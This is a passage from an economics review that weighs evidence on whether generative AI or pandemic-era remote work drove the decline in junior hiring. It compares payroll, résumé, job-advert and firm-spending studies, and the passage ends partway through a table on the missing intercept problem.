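The low breakdown value also has a milder interpretation. The earlier period runs from January 2020 to March 2022, so its largest deviation probably comes from the pandemic. Even a quarter of that deviation would be large, and later conditions may have been calmer. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method by letting researchers give some earlier periods more weight. An analyst could then give the pandemic months less weight, but would have to justify doing so. The Swedish advert data contain almost no pre-pandemic months to use instead.

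The payroll data do include quieter years, but the pandemic swing dominates them as well. In moderndid's version of the rule, M limits each step from one period to the next:

change in deviation per period after the event ≤ M × largest change per period before it

Deviations can therefore build up over time. Between 2019 and mid-2020, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed. After November 2022, an unrelated drift of 5 points a year, less than 40 percent of that swing, would produce the entire 18-point gap by June 2026. This rough calculation ignores sampling error, which would lower the breakdown value further. It suggests that the payroll result is also fragile if the pandemic is a fair guide to later disturbances, but it does not show whether the result would hold if 2018 and 2019 are the better guide.

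### Trends that absorb the effect

Researchers who find a pre-trend often add a separate time trend for the exposed group, so that the estimate reflects only departures from that trend. In the Swedish adverts, this changes the ChatGPT estimate from −0.062 to +0.018. The trend is −0.003 a month, or about 11 percent fewer adverts over the 39 months after ChatGPT's release. If exposed occupations were already on that path, the original estimate reflects the earlier decline and not an effect of AI on postings.

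But the regression fits the trend to all the months, including those after the release. An effect of AI that grows gradually looks much like a trend, so the regression can fail to separate them. Suppose exposed and other occupations moved exactly in parallel from January 2020 to November 2022, and AI then reduced adverts in exposed occupations by a further 0.3 percent every month until February 2026. The average effect over those 39 months is −0.06. A regression with one step at ChatGPT's release and no trend estimates it correctly. Adding a trend changes the estimated step to about +0.004, because the trend line accounts for the whole effect.

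The Swedish estimates would look similar whether adjusting for the trend had corrected a false effect or removed a real one. Rambachan and Roth point out that adjusting for a linear trend is valid only if the underlying difference in trends is exactly linear. Lodefalk and colleagues also tried a curved trend, and found no significant curvature and no ChatGPT effect (+0.019). This is some evidence against the AI explanation, since an effect that began in December 2022 should have made the trend curve. Fitting the trend only to the months before April 2022 would stop it from absorbing a later effect, but it would extend a trend based on two years of pandemic recruitment over the next four years.

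## Separating AI from remote work

Remote work spread during the pandemic through the same office occupations that generative AI later affected most, and much of it has lasted. According to economist David Deming's Forked Lightning essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Americans worked from home on 5 percent of workdays in 2019, more than 60 percent during the pandemic and 25 percent in May 2026. If employers who rarely see their staff are less willing to take on beginners, comparing occupations by AI exposure would make a decline caused by remote work look like an effect of AI. Lambert and Schindler tested this and concluded that remote work predicts the fall in junior hiring much better than AI does.

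### Why remote work could reduce junior hiring

A beginner is partly an investment. The firm spends wages and supervisors' time now and hopes to have an experienced employee later. In Lambert and Schindler's model, the value of that investment is:

value of a junior = (yearly profit + λ × value of a senior) ÷ (r + λ + δ)

Yearly profit from a junior is what the junior produces, minus wages and the cost of senior staff's time. λ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, r is the discount rate, and δ is the rate at which juniors leave. If juniors and seniors cost the same to recruit, firms hire them in proportion to their values.

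Suppose a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm, a junior brings in $5,000 of profit a year and takes four years to become a senior (λ = 0.25), r is 0.05 and δ is 0.20. The junior is worth (5,000 + 25,000) ÷ 0.5 = $60,000, and juniors make up 60 ÷ 160 = 37.5 percent of hires. If remote work stretches the learning time to five years (λ = 0.20) and extra supervision cuts the yearly profit to $2,000, the junior's value drops to about $48,900 and the junior share of hires to 32.8 percent. AI that did a beginner's routine tasks would also cut the yearly profit, so either cause can produce the same fall in junior hiring.

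There is good evidence that distance slows learning. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a Fortune 500 company through the office closures of 2020 and a return-to-office order in 2023. According to Lambert and Schindler, the study found that sitting near colleagues raised the feedback engineers received by 18.3 percent and improved their code, most of all for younger and newer staff. Senior engineers wrote more code at home because they spent less time mentoring. Working in another building on the same campus reduced feedback as much as working remotely did.

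This evidence covers one company and measures feedback rather than hiring. Lambert and Schindler set out to test whether firms respond by recruiting fewer beginners.

### The same occupations are exposed to both

Lambert and Schindler measure remote-work exposure by the share of an occupation's adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one remote or hybrid day. They measure AI exposure with the score by Eloundou and co-authors. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77 across 683 occupations. Software developers, accountants and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians, janitors and construction labourers are near the bottom.

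Only occupations that rank differently for AI and for remote work can help separate the two effects. Receptionists rank higher for AI than for remote work, and lawyers the reverse. Deming summarises the paper as finding that junior hiring fell more in jobs like the lawyer's than in jobs like the receptionist's.

### Results with both exposures together

The outcomes are the junior share of the 243 million new hires in Lambert and Schindler's résumé data, and the share of their 407 million adverts that ask for three years' experience or less, in four English-speaking countries. The main regression compares 2017–2019 with 2023–2025:

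junior share = b₁ × Remote × After + b₂ × AI × After + fixed effects + error

Remote and AI are the exposure scores, in standard deviations, and After is 1 from 2023 onwards. Lambert and Schindler estimate the effects of remote work and AI separately and then together. They do this by occupation and state, and again by broad occupation group and firm.

The table gives the change in the junior share, in percentage points, for each extra standard deviation of exposure.

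| Outcome and unit | Remote work, alone | Remote work, with AI | AI, alone | AI, with remote work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires, by state and occupation | −1.69* | −1.42* | −1.34* | −0.41 |
| Hires, by firm and occupation group | −1.88* | −1.57* | −1.59* | −0.45 |
| Adverts, by state and occupation | −1.04* | −1.12* | −0.63* | +0.11 |
| Adverts, by firm and occupation group | −1.29* | −1.17* | −1.03* | −0.15 |

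\* Statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

The remote-work estimates hardly change when AI exposure is included, whereas the AI estimates lose at least two thirds of their size and all their statistical significance. The arithmetic of an omitted variable explains why. In the state comparison of hires, an occupation with one standard deviation more AI exposure has about 0.66 of a standard deviation more remote-work exposure. A study that looked only at AI would therefore find:

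−0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42) = −1.35

This matches the estimate for AI alone, apart from rounding. Such a study would attribute 1.34 points to AI, but about 0.9 of those points would be due to remote work.

The effects were larger by 2025 than these averages suggest. When each exposure is considered separately, a gap of two standard deviations predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires and about 3 points in the share of low-experience adverts. In Lambert and Schindler's example of the remote-work gap, about one in 20 new hires in financial analysis has shifted from junior to senior, relative to carpentry.

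Neither AI estimate in the state comparison is significant, but the 95 percent range for hires, about −1.1 to +0.3, still allows an effect nearly as large as the one found for AI alone. The range for adverts, about −0.3 to +0.5, excludes the original estimate of −0.63. The evidence against a separate AI effect is therefore stronger for adverts than for hires.

Offices closed in 2020, but the junior share of hires fell sharply only in late 2022, which raises a question for the remote-work explanation. By 2025 the share was 8 to 11 points below its 2019 level in the four countries. Lambert and Schindler suggest that employers adjusted their hiring late, as emergency arrangements became permanent in 2022 and 2023. Deming emphasises that the junior share was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That early drop counts against AI as the first cause, but higher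 interest rates, as well as remote work, could have contributed to it.

### How well the result holds up

Lambert and Schindler repeated the analysis with two other AI measures and another remote-work measure, whether a job could be done from home. Remote work predicts a fall in the junior share in all 24 combinations of measures, outcomes and units, and the fall is significant in 22 of them.

The AI result depends more on the choice of remote-work measure. AI exposure predicts a significant fall at the 5 percent level in only 2 of the 12 combinations that use actual remote-work offers, but in 6 of the 12 that use whether the job could be done from home. The main comparison sets what employers actually offered against what AI could in principle do, and a record of behaviour may simply predict later hiring better. But the home-working measure is cruder, so it may also leave the AI score to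 capture some of remote work's effect. When a score based on people's use of Claude replaces the AI score, remote work still has a much larger effect than AI exposure.

The result for hires also depends heavily on clerical work. Lambert and Schindler repeated the analysis 18 times, leaving out one broad occupation group each time. Remote work remained significant in every case, but AI regained much of its effect on hires when they left out office and administrative support.

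| Junior share of hires | Remote work, all occupations | AI, all occupations | Remote work, without office support | AI, without office support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By state and occupation | −1.42 | −0.41 | −1.11 | −0.88 |
| By firm and occupation group | −1.57 | −0.45 | −1.14 | −1.03 |

Without office support, the AI estimate in the firm comparison is significant at the 1 percent level and almost as large as the remote-work estimate. Lambert and Schindler describe the ranking as robust to this test, which is accurate for the remote-work estimate but overstated for the AI estimate. For adverts, leaving out office support makes little difference, and AI still shows no effect.

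Clerical occupations are important for separating the effects of AI and remote work because many have high AI exposure but little remote work. However, they may be a poor place to look for AI's effect on the junior share, which changes little where most staff already count as junior.

One of the paper's checks addresses the problem of high starting shares by using the logarithm of the ratio of junior to senior hires. With that measure, neither AI exposure nor remote-work exposure has a significant effect on hires in the state comparison. In the other three comparisons, remote work still has a significant negative effect, but AI does not.

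Errors in the AI score could also make AI's effect look like an effect of remote work. To test this, Lambert and Schindler simulated data in which AI caused the entire fall in the junior share of hires, 1.83 points per standard deviation, and remote work caused none of it. They then added random error to the AI score. When the score contained as much error as real information, remote work wrongly appeared to be the dominant cause in only 4.8 percent of 500 runs.

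That rate is low partly because a result counted as wrong only if the remote-work estimate was significant and at least three times as large as an insignificant AI estimate. At the same level of error, the median estimates were −0.79 for remote work and −0.93 for AI, so almost half of the effect was typically attributed to remote work, which had none. The real estimates are much more lopsided, at −1.42 for remote work and −0.41 for AI. Random error could account for part of remote work's lead, but probably not all.

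Remote-work exposure may itself be a proxy for another factor. In the state comparisons, an unmeasured factor would have to explain 4 to 8 percent of the remaining variation in both exposure and junior hiring to reduce the estimate for remote work alone to zero. For AI alone, 0.4 to 2 percent would be enough. The share of graduates in an occupation is an obvious candidate, since controlling for it halves the gap in the Stanford payroll study. Lambert and Schindler do not control for it in their main comparison.

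### Firms that actually offered remote work

Exposure scores describe occupations, so Lambert and Schindler also looked at whether individual firms offered remote work. They counted a firm as offering it if any of its adverts in 2021 or 2022 mentioned remote work. They then compared groups of jobs with similar exposure to both remote work and AI, at firms that had offered remote work and firms that had not.

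The junior share of hires fell by 1.28 points more at firms that had offered remote work, and by 1.00 point more after controlling for both exposure scores. For low-experience adverts, the extra fall was 1.33 points, or 0.97 with the same controls. This is better evidence than the occupation scores alone, because firms with a similar mix of jobs made different choices about remote work.

Firms may still have differed in ways that affected both choices. A firm that offered remote work in 2021 may have been growing quickly and may have cut back harder afterwards, and it may also have been more likely to use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues and Deming both cite research by Gregor Schubert showing that firms that took up remote work during the pandemic later invested more in AI, so AI could have caused some of the 1-point fall. Lambert and Schindler could not run the equivalent test for AI because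 they had no comparable measure of firms' AI use.

The analysis also covers only relative hiring, and the fixed effects remove any fall in the junior share common to all occupations, so the results cannot show how much of the overall decline in that share, 8 to 11 points, came from remote work. Lambert and Schindler say their findings do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market, and their data stop in 2025, before firms had much experience with AI agents.

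### The payroll data point the other way

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation in the ADP records and found little support for it. Without a remote-work control, the gap in employment growth at ages 22 to 25 between the occupations most and least exposed to AI is 17.9 points. It is 15.2 points after controlling for Lambert and Schindler's remote-work measure, and 17.3 points after controlling for whether the work could be done from home. In the larger set of firms, the gap is 19.3 points without either control, 18.5 with the first and 17.1 with the second.

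Brynjolfsson and colleagues also split occupations by whether people could do the work from home. In both groups, young workers' employment grew more slowly in the occupations more exposed to AI. The result for jobs that people cannot do from home is more useful, because remote work is unlikely to have disrupted the training of bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks. However, few jobs that people must do in person are highly exposed to AI, so the researchers had to combine the two most exposed fifths of occupations.

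Lambert and Schindler's state-by-occupation regression was also run on the ADP data to find out why the results differed. In this version, the junior share is the share of new hires who are young. The table gives the AI estimates relative to 2019, in percentage points per standard deviation.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | −0.48 | −1.06 |
| AI with remote work | −0.64 | −1.52 |

When remote work is the only exposure included, its 2025 estimate is just −0.32, which is not significant. When both exposures are included, AI's effect grows and remote work's shrinks. The opposite happens in the résumé data.

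AI exposure and remote-work exposure rise together, so the AI estimate can grow from −1.06 to −1.52 only if the remote-work estimate has become positive. The ADP data would then imply that remote work raised the junior share at a given level of AI exposure, which does not fit the evidence on supervision and learning. When two scores overlap this much, small differences in the data can shift a large part of the effect from one to the other. The baseline is also unstable, since the estimate for AI alone was already −0.43 in 2018, nearly the same as in 2022. Only the estimates from 2023 onwards stand out from ordinary variation.

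Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the different datasets, since the regression is the same. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the outcome variable differs. They define juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler use Revelio's seniority label, so a shift towards hiring older people for the same entry-level jobs would show up much more strongly in the payroll results.

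Lambert and Schindler find the same pattern in their American data alone, with −1.40 for remote work and −0.35 for AI, so nationality does not explain the difference. The remaining possible explanations are how each source defines a junior and which kinds of firms and workers it covers. Nobody has yet applied both definitions to the same hires, so it is unclear which explanation matters more.

### Swedish adverts for jobs that people cannot do from home

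In Sweden, the fall in job adverts after ChatGPT's release appears only in occupations with little scope for remote work. Lodefalk and colleagues split occupations at the median of a home-working score and estimated the effects of the Riksbank's rate rise and of ChatGPT's release separately for each half.

In the 187 occupations better suited to remote work, the extra change in AI-exposed adverts after ChatGPT was close to zero (−0.005 in logs). These adverts fell when interest rates rose instead (−0.138). In the other 182 occupations, the extra change after ChatGPT was −0.233, or about 21 percent fewer adverts, which is significant at the 1 percent level.

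In the Swedish study, the extra fall was smaller where people can work remotely. If remote work were the real cause of the apparent AI effect, the fall should have been larger there. Lodefalk and colleagues propose that remote work reduces the impact of AI, but they do not test this.

The result does not directly contradict Lambert and Schindler, because the Swedish figures count adverts for all levels of experience. Remote work could have moved recruitment from beginners to experienced staff without changing the total. The split also has the same weaknesses as the main Swedish estimate, which changes with the AI score used and does not hold under modest departures from parallel trends. On-site jobs that are exposed to AI are uncommon, so a few clerical occupations may account for much of the 21 percent.

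### Graduate unemployment and the order of events

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) estimate that remote work accounts for 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since before the pandemic. If the rise was 2 percentage points, remote work would account for about 1.3 of them. According to Lambert and Schindler, the increase began before generative AI spread and was concentrated in jobs that people can do remotely rather than in jobs exposed to AI. The estimate supports their case with a different outcome, graduate unemployment. But it covers roughly five years from before to after the pandemic, so we can learn little from it about how much AI has contributed since.

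Deming argues in Forked Lightning that remote work made entry-level office jobs more vulnerable to AI, so the two should not be treated as competing explanations. These jobs used to combine routine tasks with an apprenticeship. Remote work made the apprenticeship harder to provide. It also let firms recruit experienced people who live far away, which reduced the incentive to train their own.

Staff working from home had to put more of their work in writing, such as customer service tickets, shared documents and message threads. Deming compares this to the shipping container, which put loose cargo into standard boxes that machines could move. Once office tasks existed as digital records, AI could take over the routine part of junior jobs.

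If this is right, a regression cannot divide the decline neatly between the two causes. Suppose remote work led a firm to digitise its paperwork, and the firm then used AI to do that paperwork instead of hiring a trainee. If either change had not happened, the firm would have hired the trainee. A regression that controls for AI exposure but not for actual AI use could attribute the whole loss to remote work.

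The argument also implies that the junior share should have fallen most where exposure to both AI and remote work was high, by more than the sum of the separate effects. Lambert and Schindler added a term for the combination of the two exposures, and their results do not show this. The term is close to zero in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, which compares hires by state and occupation, it is positive (+0.66) and significant, meaning the combined decline was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. An occupation one standard deviation above average on both exposures lost 0.93 points of its junior share, compared with 1.63 points for an occupation one standard deviation above average on remote work alone.

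This is evidence that AI and remote work had not reinforced each other by 2025, though it relies on a score for what AI could do rather than on firms' use of it. Deming thinks the release of Claude Code in May 2025 is a better starting date for AI's effect than the release of ChatGPT. If so, most of the effect he describes would come after these data end.

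## Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

Occupations highly exposed to AI also faced other shocks, and occupation-level data cannot fully separate the effects of those shocks from the effects of AI. With firm-level data, researchers can compare more and less exposed jobs at the same employer, or compare employers that use AI with employers that don't.

### More and less exposed jobs at the same firm

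Suppose a software company and a warehouse operator each employ 100 young people. The software company has 90 in jobs exposed to AI and 10 in less exposed jobs, and the warehouse operator has the reverse. The software company then loses customers and cuts both kinds of job by 20 percent, while the warehouse operator cuts nothing.

| Young workers at both firms | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
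| Exposed jobs | 100 | 82 | −18% |
| Less exposed jobs | 100 | 98 | −2% |

An analyst who compares occupations finds a 16-point gap, although neither firm treated exposed jobs differently from the rest.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues remove this kind of gap from the payroll data with a regression for each age group:

ln(expected employment at firm f, in exposure fifth q, in month t) = G(q,t) + A(f,q) + B(f,t)

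A is a fixed effect for each firm's usual mix of jobs. B is a fixed effect for each firm in each month, so it accounts for the effect of the software company's lost customers. G is the resulting change in each exposure fifth since November 2022, relative to the least exposed fifth at the same firm. The equation is a Poisson regression, a method for counts that can handle the many firms with no young workers in some fifths.

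By June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 6.8 log points, or about 7 percent, relative to the least exposed fifth at the same firm. The gap across occupations in the corresponding panel is 19 log points, so most of it disappears in comparisons within firms. The second most exposed fifth lost more, 11.3 log points, whereas one would expect the most exposed fifth to lose the most if exposure to AI drove the losses.

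These estimates also changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised their data. The table shows the relative change for workers aged 22 to 25, in log points.

| Release and sample | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, firms with at least 10 workers of this age every month | −11.7* | −10.5* |
| August 2026, same restriction | −5.3 | −12.8* |
| August 2026, almost no restriction | −6.8* | −11.3* |

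\* Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The second release matches job titles to exposure scores more accurately, fills in missing titles and adds eleven months of data. With the same restriction on firms, the estimate for the most exposed fifth shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The extra months should have made the estimate larger, since the headcount gap widened over that time.

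A small gap between exposed and less exposed jobs within firms does not prove that AI's effect is small. If a call-centre contractor loses clients to chatbots and shrinks in every department, the firm-by-month control removes that loss even though AI caused it. The control also does not remove other shocks that hit exposed jobs harder than other jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot check which firms in their data use AI, because ADP removes the firms' identities.

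### How Hosseini and Lichtinger identify adopters

Hosseini and Lichtinger identify firms that use AI from their job adverts. They searched 198.8 million US adverts published since September 2021 and found 603,152 that contained terms such as "ChatGPT", "LLM" or "prompt engineering". They then used a language model to select the adverts for what they call GenAI integrators, people hired to introduce or run generative AI in a firm's work. This left 131,845 adverts, about one in 1,500 of the original set.

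A firm counts as an adopter if it published at least one integrator advert by March 2025, and its adoption date is the date of its first such advert. Of the 281,111 firms in the sample, 10,433 are adopters. They make up 3.7 percent of firms but 16 percent of the jobs. About 30 firms a month adopted before 2023, 456 adopted in August 2023, and roughly 400 a month adopted through 2024.

As a check, Hosseini and Lichtinger searched 18.3 million job descriptions that workers had written on their LinkedIn profiles. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share mentioning generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms. The adverts therefore identify firms where more people work with AI.

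They also pick out an unusual group of firms.

| Average firm, 2015–2025 | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 546 | 108 |
| Junior share of staff | 41% | 55% |
| Share of juniors in highly exposed jobs | 47% | 22% |
| Share of firms in the information sector | 24% | 6% |
| Share of firms in professional services | 28% | 15% |

### Three estimates of the fall in junior employment

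The simplest estimate is a difference-in-differences that compares log junior employment at adopters and other firms in each quarter. The gap stayed level from 2015 to the end of 2022. Junior employment at adopters then began to fall relative to other firms in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower than the earlier pattern implied. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters since 2015, and that trend did not change.

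The triple difference compares juniors with seniors at the same firm. It controls for each firm in each quarter and for each combination of industry, seniority level and quarter, which removes industry-wide changes such as technology firms cutting back on juniors. This estimate also falls by about 9 percent over six quarters.

The two results are not fully consistent. If senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than at other firms while junior employment fell by 9 percent, the gap between juniors and seniors should have widened by more than 9 percent. It should also have been widening before 2022, but Hosseini and Lichtinger find it flat from 2018, apart from a dip in early 2021. This may be because the regressions cover somewhat different firms, since only firms with both juniors and seniors contribute to the triple difference.

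The third design is an event study that compares each adopting firm with firms that had not adopted, before and after its first advert. Because firms adopted at different times, the results are lined up by the number of quarters since adoption. Junior employment does not differ significantly between the two groups in the eight quarters before the advert. At adopting firms, it begins to fall relative to non-adopters about two quarters afterwards and is 8 percent lower after eight. Senior employment shows no comparable fall.

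The data end in early 2025, so only firms that adopted by the first quarter of 2023 could be observed for eight quarters after adoption. They were probably about a tenth of all adopters, and more than half of them had advertised for such work before ChatGPT existed. These were presumably among the most technical firms in the country, and their first two years after adoption coincided with the technology industry's cutbacks. The event study controls for each firm and each quarter but not for each industry in each quarter, so unlike the triple difference, it does not remove the effect of a slump in technology hiring.

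Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared jobs highly exposed to AI with barely exposed ones inside each firm. From 2018 to 2022, adopters expanded exposed jobs faster than other firms did, at both junior and senior levels. After ChatGPT's release, this gap between adopters and other firms shrank for junior jobs, from about 0.14 in logs to 0.07 by early 2025, while for senior jobs it kept growing, to 0.22.

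The loss therefore falls on juniors in exposed jobs, as expected under targeted substitution, but it also reverses half of an earlier gain. Total junior employment at adopters did not surge before 2023, which is why Hosseini and Lichtinger argue that a boom and bust cannot explain their results. But in exposed jobs, where the later fall is concentrated, junior employment at adopters had been growing quickly for at least four years.

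### Fewer hires, and different junior adverts

Relative to other firms, the average adopter hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter after the start of 2023, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Promotions barely rose. The fall in junior employment came from lower hiring, as in the payroll data.

Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop of 4.0 hires as about 80 percent, measured against an average of 5.06 junior hires per firm before 2023. That average appears to cover all firms, most of which are small. The average adopter hired about 30 people a quarter over the whole period, roughly half of them junior, so a drop of 4 from 15 is about 27 percent. The smaller figure also fits the employment results better, since a net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter adds up to about 17 over six quarters, or 8 percent of the roughly 226 juniors at an average adopter.

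Even 27 percent may overstate what adopters did differently, because this regression uses the number of hires rather than its log. If every firm cut junior hiring by 20 percent, the average adopter would hire 3 fewer juniors a quarter, and the average non-adopter, which hires about 4, would hire 0.8 fewer. The regression would then show that hiring fell by 2.2 more juniors at adopters, although all firms had made the same percentage cut. The employment estimates use logs and do not have this problem.

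Hosseini and Lichtinger also looked at what junior jobs involve. In their model, three effects can reduce demand for junior workers, even though experiments find that AI usually helps beginners more than experts on a given task. As a hypothetical example, suppose a firm needs 100 hours of junior work a week.

1. AI takes over 20 of those hours, which leaves 80. This is the displacement effect.
2. Juniors using AI do the remaining work 10 percent faster, so it takes about 73 hours. This is the productivity effect.
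3. With AI's help, juniors take on 5 hours of work that seniors used to do, for a total of 78 hours. This is the reallocation effect.

In this model, which holds output constant, the firm now needs 22 percent less junior time. If AI made the firm's product cheaper and sales rose by 30 percent, the firm would need slightly more junior time than before.

To test for displacement and reallocation effects, one study used a language model to match 355,013 adverts from 1,000 firms to tasks in the O*NET database. It compared how often each task appeared in adverts before and after the end of 2022. At firms that adopted AI, a task one standard deviation more exposed to AI became about 4 percent rarer in junior adverts, relative to firms that did not, equivalent to a fall from 10 percent of adverts to about 9.6 percent. The gap between the least and most exposed tasks is about four times as large.

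AI-exposed tasks became rarer in junior adverts but not in senior ones. The difference is only just significant at the 5 percent level in one version of the test (p = 0.049) and not significant in the other (p = 0.072). Tasks that used to belong to seniors did not move into junior adverts, which was the one effect that could have raised demand for juniors. The statistical evidence is modest, but it concerns the content of the work, and a hiring freeze would give firms no obvious reason to drop AI-exposed tasks from junior adverts in particular.

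### What else could distinguish adopters

*AI and Labor Around the World* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) gives four reasons why it is hard to isolate AI's effect by comparing adopters with other firms. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise them, firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption poorly, firms may act on their expectations before they adopt, and one firm's adoption affects other firms. All four problems affect Hosseini and Lichtinger's design. Chandar also co-wrote the Stanford payroll study.

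The most serious problem with this comparison is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company that decides to replace a large team of beginners with a small team of specialists may advertise for an AI engineer and stop recruiting trainees in the same quarter. Both would then result from the change in strategy. Controlling for each firm in each quarter does not solve this problem, because the strategy affects juniors and seniors differently. Remote work is another possible common cause, since firms that adopted it went on to invest more in AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger's main estimates do not control for remote work.

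They tested whether employment at firms that adopt AI is unusually sensitive to interest rates. Using other researchers' measures of surprises in Federal Reserve announcements between 2015 and 2021, they looked at employment in the quarter after each one. More sensitive firms should have shrunk more than others after a surprise rate increase. Adopters' total employment instead grew slightly more than that of other firms (a coefficient of 0.046, with a standard error of 0.020), and their junior employment did not differ significantly (0.018, standard error 0.025). Results over longer periods of up to eight quarters were similar.

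This makes interest rates a less likely explanation for the gap between adopters and other firms, but does not rule them out. The rate surprises of those years were tiny compared with the rise that began in March 2022, and firms that barely reacted to small changes might still have reacted to a large one.

### Missed users and early cuts

Identifying AI adopters by their job adverts misses firms that use AI without hiring anyone to introduce it. The Census Bureau's surveys found that 17 to 20 percent of US businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. In *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, the figure was 69 percent. Both figures are far above the 3.7 percent that Hosseini and Lichtinger found, although their data end earlier.

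If many of the comparison firms use AI too, the comparison understates its effect. Suppose AI cut junior jobs by 12 percent at every firm that used it, and two thirds of the comparison firms used it without advertising AI jobs. The comparison firms would lose 8 percent of their junior jobs on average, and the measured gap would be only 4 percentage points. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore call their definition of adoption conservative. But nine in ten of the executives surveyed reported no effect of AI on employment at their own firm over the past three years. Light use may not change hiring much, in which case the comparison would understate the effect only slightly.

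The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment at adopters started falling in the first quarter of 2023, when only about 5 percent of them had advertised for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring in anticipation of AI, since leaving a post empty costs less than laying someone off later. They note that mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors began rising steeply at the end of 2022 and had tripled by the second quarter of 2023. If managers expected too much too soon, the fall in junior jobs could be temporary.

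The event study does not support this account. If firms had cut junior hiring in early 2023 and advertised for AI specialists in 2024, junior employment would have fallen before the adverts, and it did not. The sizes of the estimated falls do not match either. By mid-2024, about six in ten adopters had published their first advert, most of them within the past year. If junior employment starts to fall two quarters after the advert and takes another six quarters to fall by 8 percent, junior employment across all adopters would have been down by only about 1 percent by then, but the difference-in-differences estimate is a 9 percent fall.

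New companies may account for part of the mismatch. The difference-in-differences controls for the average difference between adopters and other firms, but not for each firm's usual number of juniors. A start-up that first appears in the data in 2023, with five juniors and an advert for an AI engineer, lowers the adopters' average although it has cut no jobs. The event study avoids this problem by comparing each firm with its own past. It is the more believable design, but its estimated effect is smaller and appears later, and its estimate after eight quarters is based on the earliest adopters.

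### Firms that pay for AI

Payments are a more direct sign of AI use than adverts. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked records from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, to Revelio's career histories for 21,559 US firms. Kharazian and Stevens work at Ramp and Simon at Revelio Labs. They count a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it paid AI suppliers at least $100.

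Kharazian and colleagues then split the 5,633 adopters by monthly AI spending per employee in the first three months. The top third, the high-intensity group, spent about $34 and the rest about $3. Firms that never adopted were already growing more slowly before the others adopted, so they are a poor comparison group. The researchers therefore compare each adopter with firms in the same spending group that adopted later, using only the months before those firms adopted.

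| Average change over 24 months after adoption | High-intensity adopters | Low-intensity adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | +10.2%* | −0.6% |
| Entry-level employment | +12.0%* | −1.7% |
| Entry-level share of staff | +1.1 points* | −0.5 points* |
| Share of staff who are managers or above | −1.5 points* | +0.7 points* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

One study found that entry-level jobs grew at the firms that spent most on AI, the opposite of what Hosseini and Lichtinger found. Both studies define juniors the same way, so the definition does not explain the difference.

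Part of the difference in hiring comes from the kind of firm that adopts AI. High-intensity adopters had 27 employees on average, about ten of them entry-level, so a 12 percent rise in entry-level staff is roughly one extra person. More than a third of all adopters in the Ramp data had venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and recruit in the same month, and comparing it with one that has yet to raise money would make the hiring look like an effect of AI.

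The size of the gains also suggests that something else drove both adoption and growth. After 18 months, high-intensity adopters were about 32 percent larger than their comparison group, although the typical firm among them initially spent only about $900 a month on AI, a small fraction of one salary. The gain in total employment is statistically significant in only one sector, information. In three of the eleven months tested before adoption, the adopters already differed significantly from their comparison group.

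Low-intensity adopters, with 193 employees on average, are closer in size to the firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study. Their entry-level share fell and their share of managers rose, a weaker form of the same pattern. The 95 percent range for the change in their entry-level employment is about −5 to +2 percent. An effect that begins after two quarters and reaches −8 percent after eight would average −3 or −4 percent over the period, which is within that range, so both studies can be right about larger firms.

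Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 executives how they expected AI to affect their workforce. Larger companies were more likely to expect cuts in routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones were more likely to expect growth in technical jobs. Most firms made only shallow use of AI, mainly through subscriptions.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), an earlier study by Stevens, used Ramp's records to examine spending on freelancers. According to Kharazian and colleagues, firms that had spent heavily on online freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT later adopted AI more intensively and cut their freelance spending. Each dollar cut from freelance spending was accompanied by about three cents more spending on AI. Either AI does the same work at a tiny fraction of the price, or most of the savings had nothing to do with AI. Freelancers are also easier to drop than employees, and many are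 experienced, so the result is weak evidence about trainees.

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, found that AI raised labour productivity at European firms by 4 percent without reducing total employment. Junior jobs could still have fallen if the same firms hired enough experienced staff to make up the difference.

### From a gap between firms to the whole economy

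Even a perfect comparison of firms that adopt AI with firms that do not would measure only the difference between them. Any effect the two groups share cancels out, which economists call the missing intercept problem.

AI adopters account for 16 percent of the jobs in Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample but only about 12 percent of the junior workers, because their staff are more senior. The table starts with 1,000 juniors, 120 of them at adopters, and shows three situations that would produce the same measured gap of 9 percent.

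| | Juniors at adopters | Juniors at other firms | All juniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Adopters cut junior jobs and other firms do not change | 109 | 880 | 989 |
| Other firms hire the juniors whom adopters would have hired | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |
| Junior jobs also fall by 10 percent everywhere | 98 | 792 | 890 |

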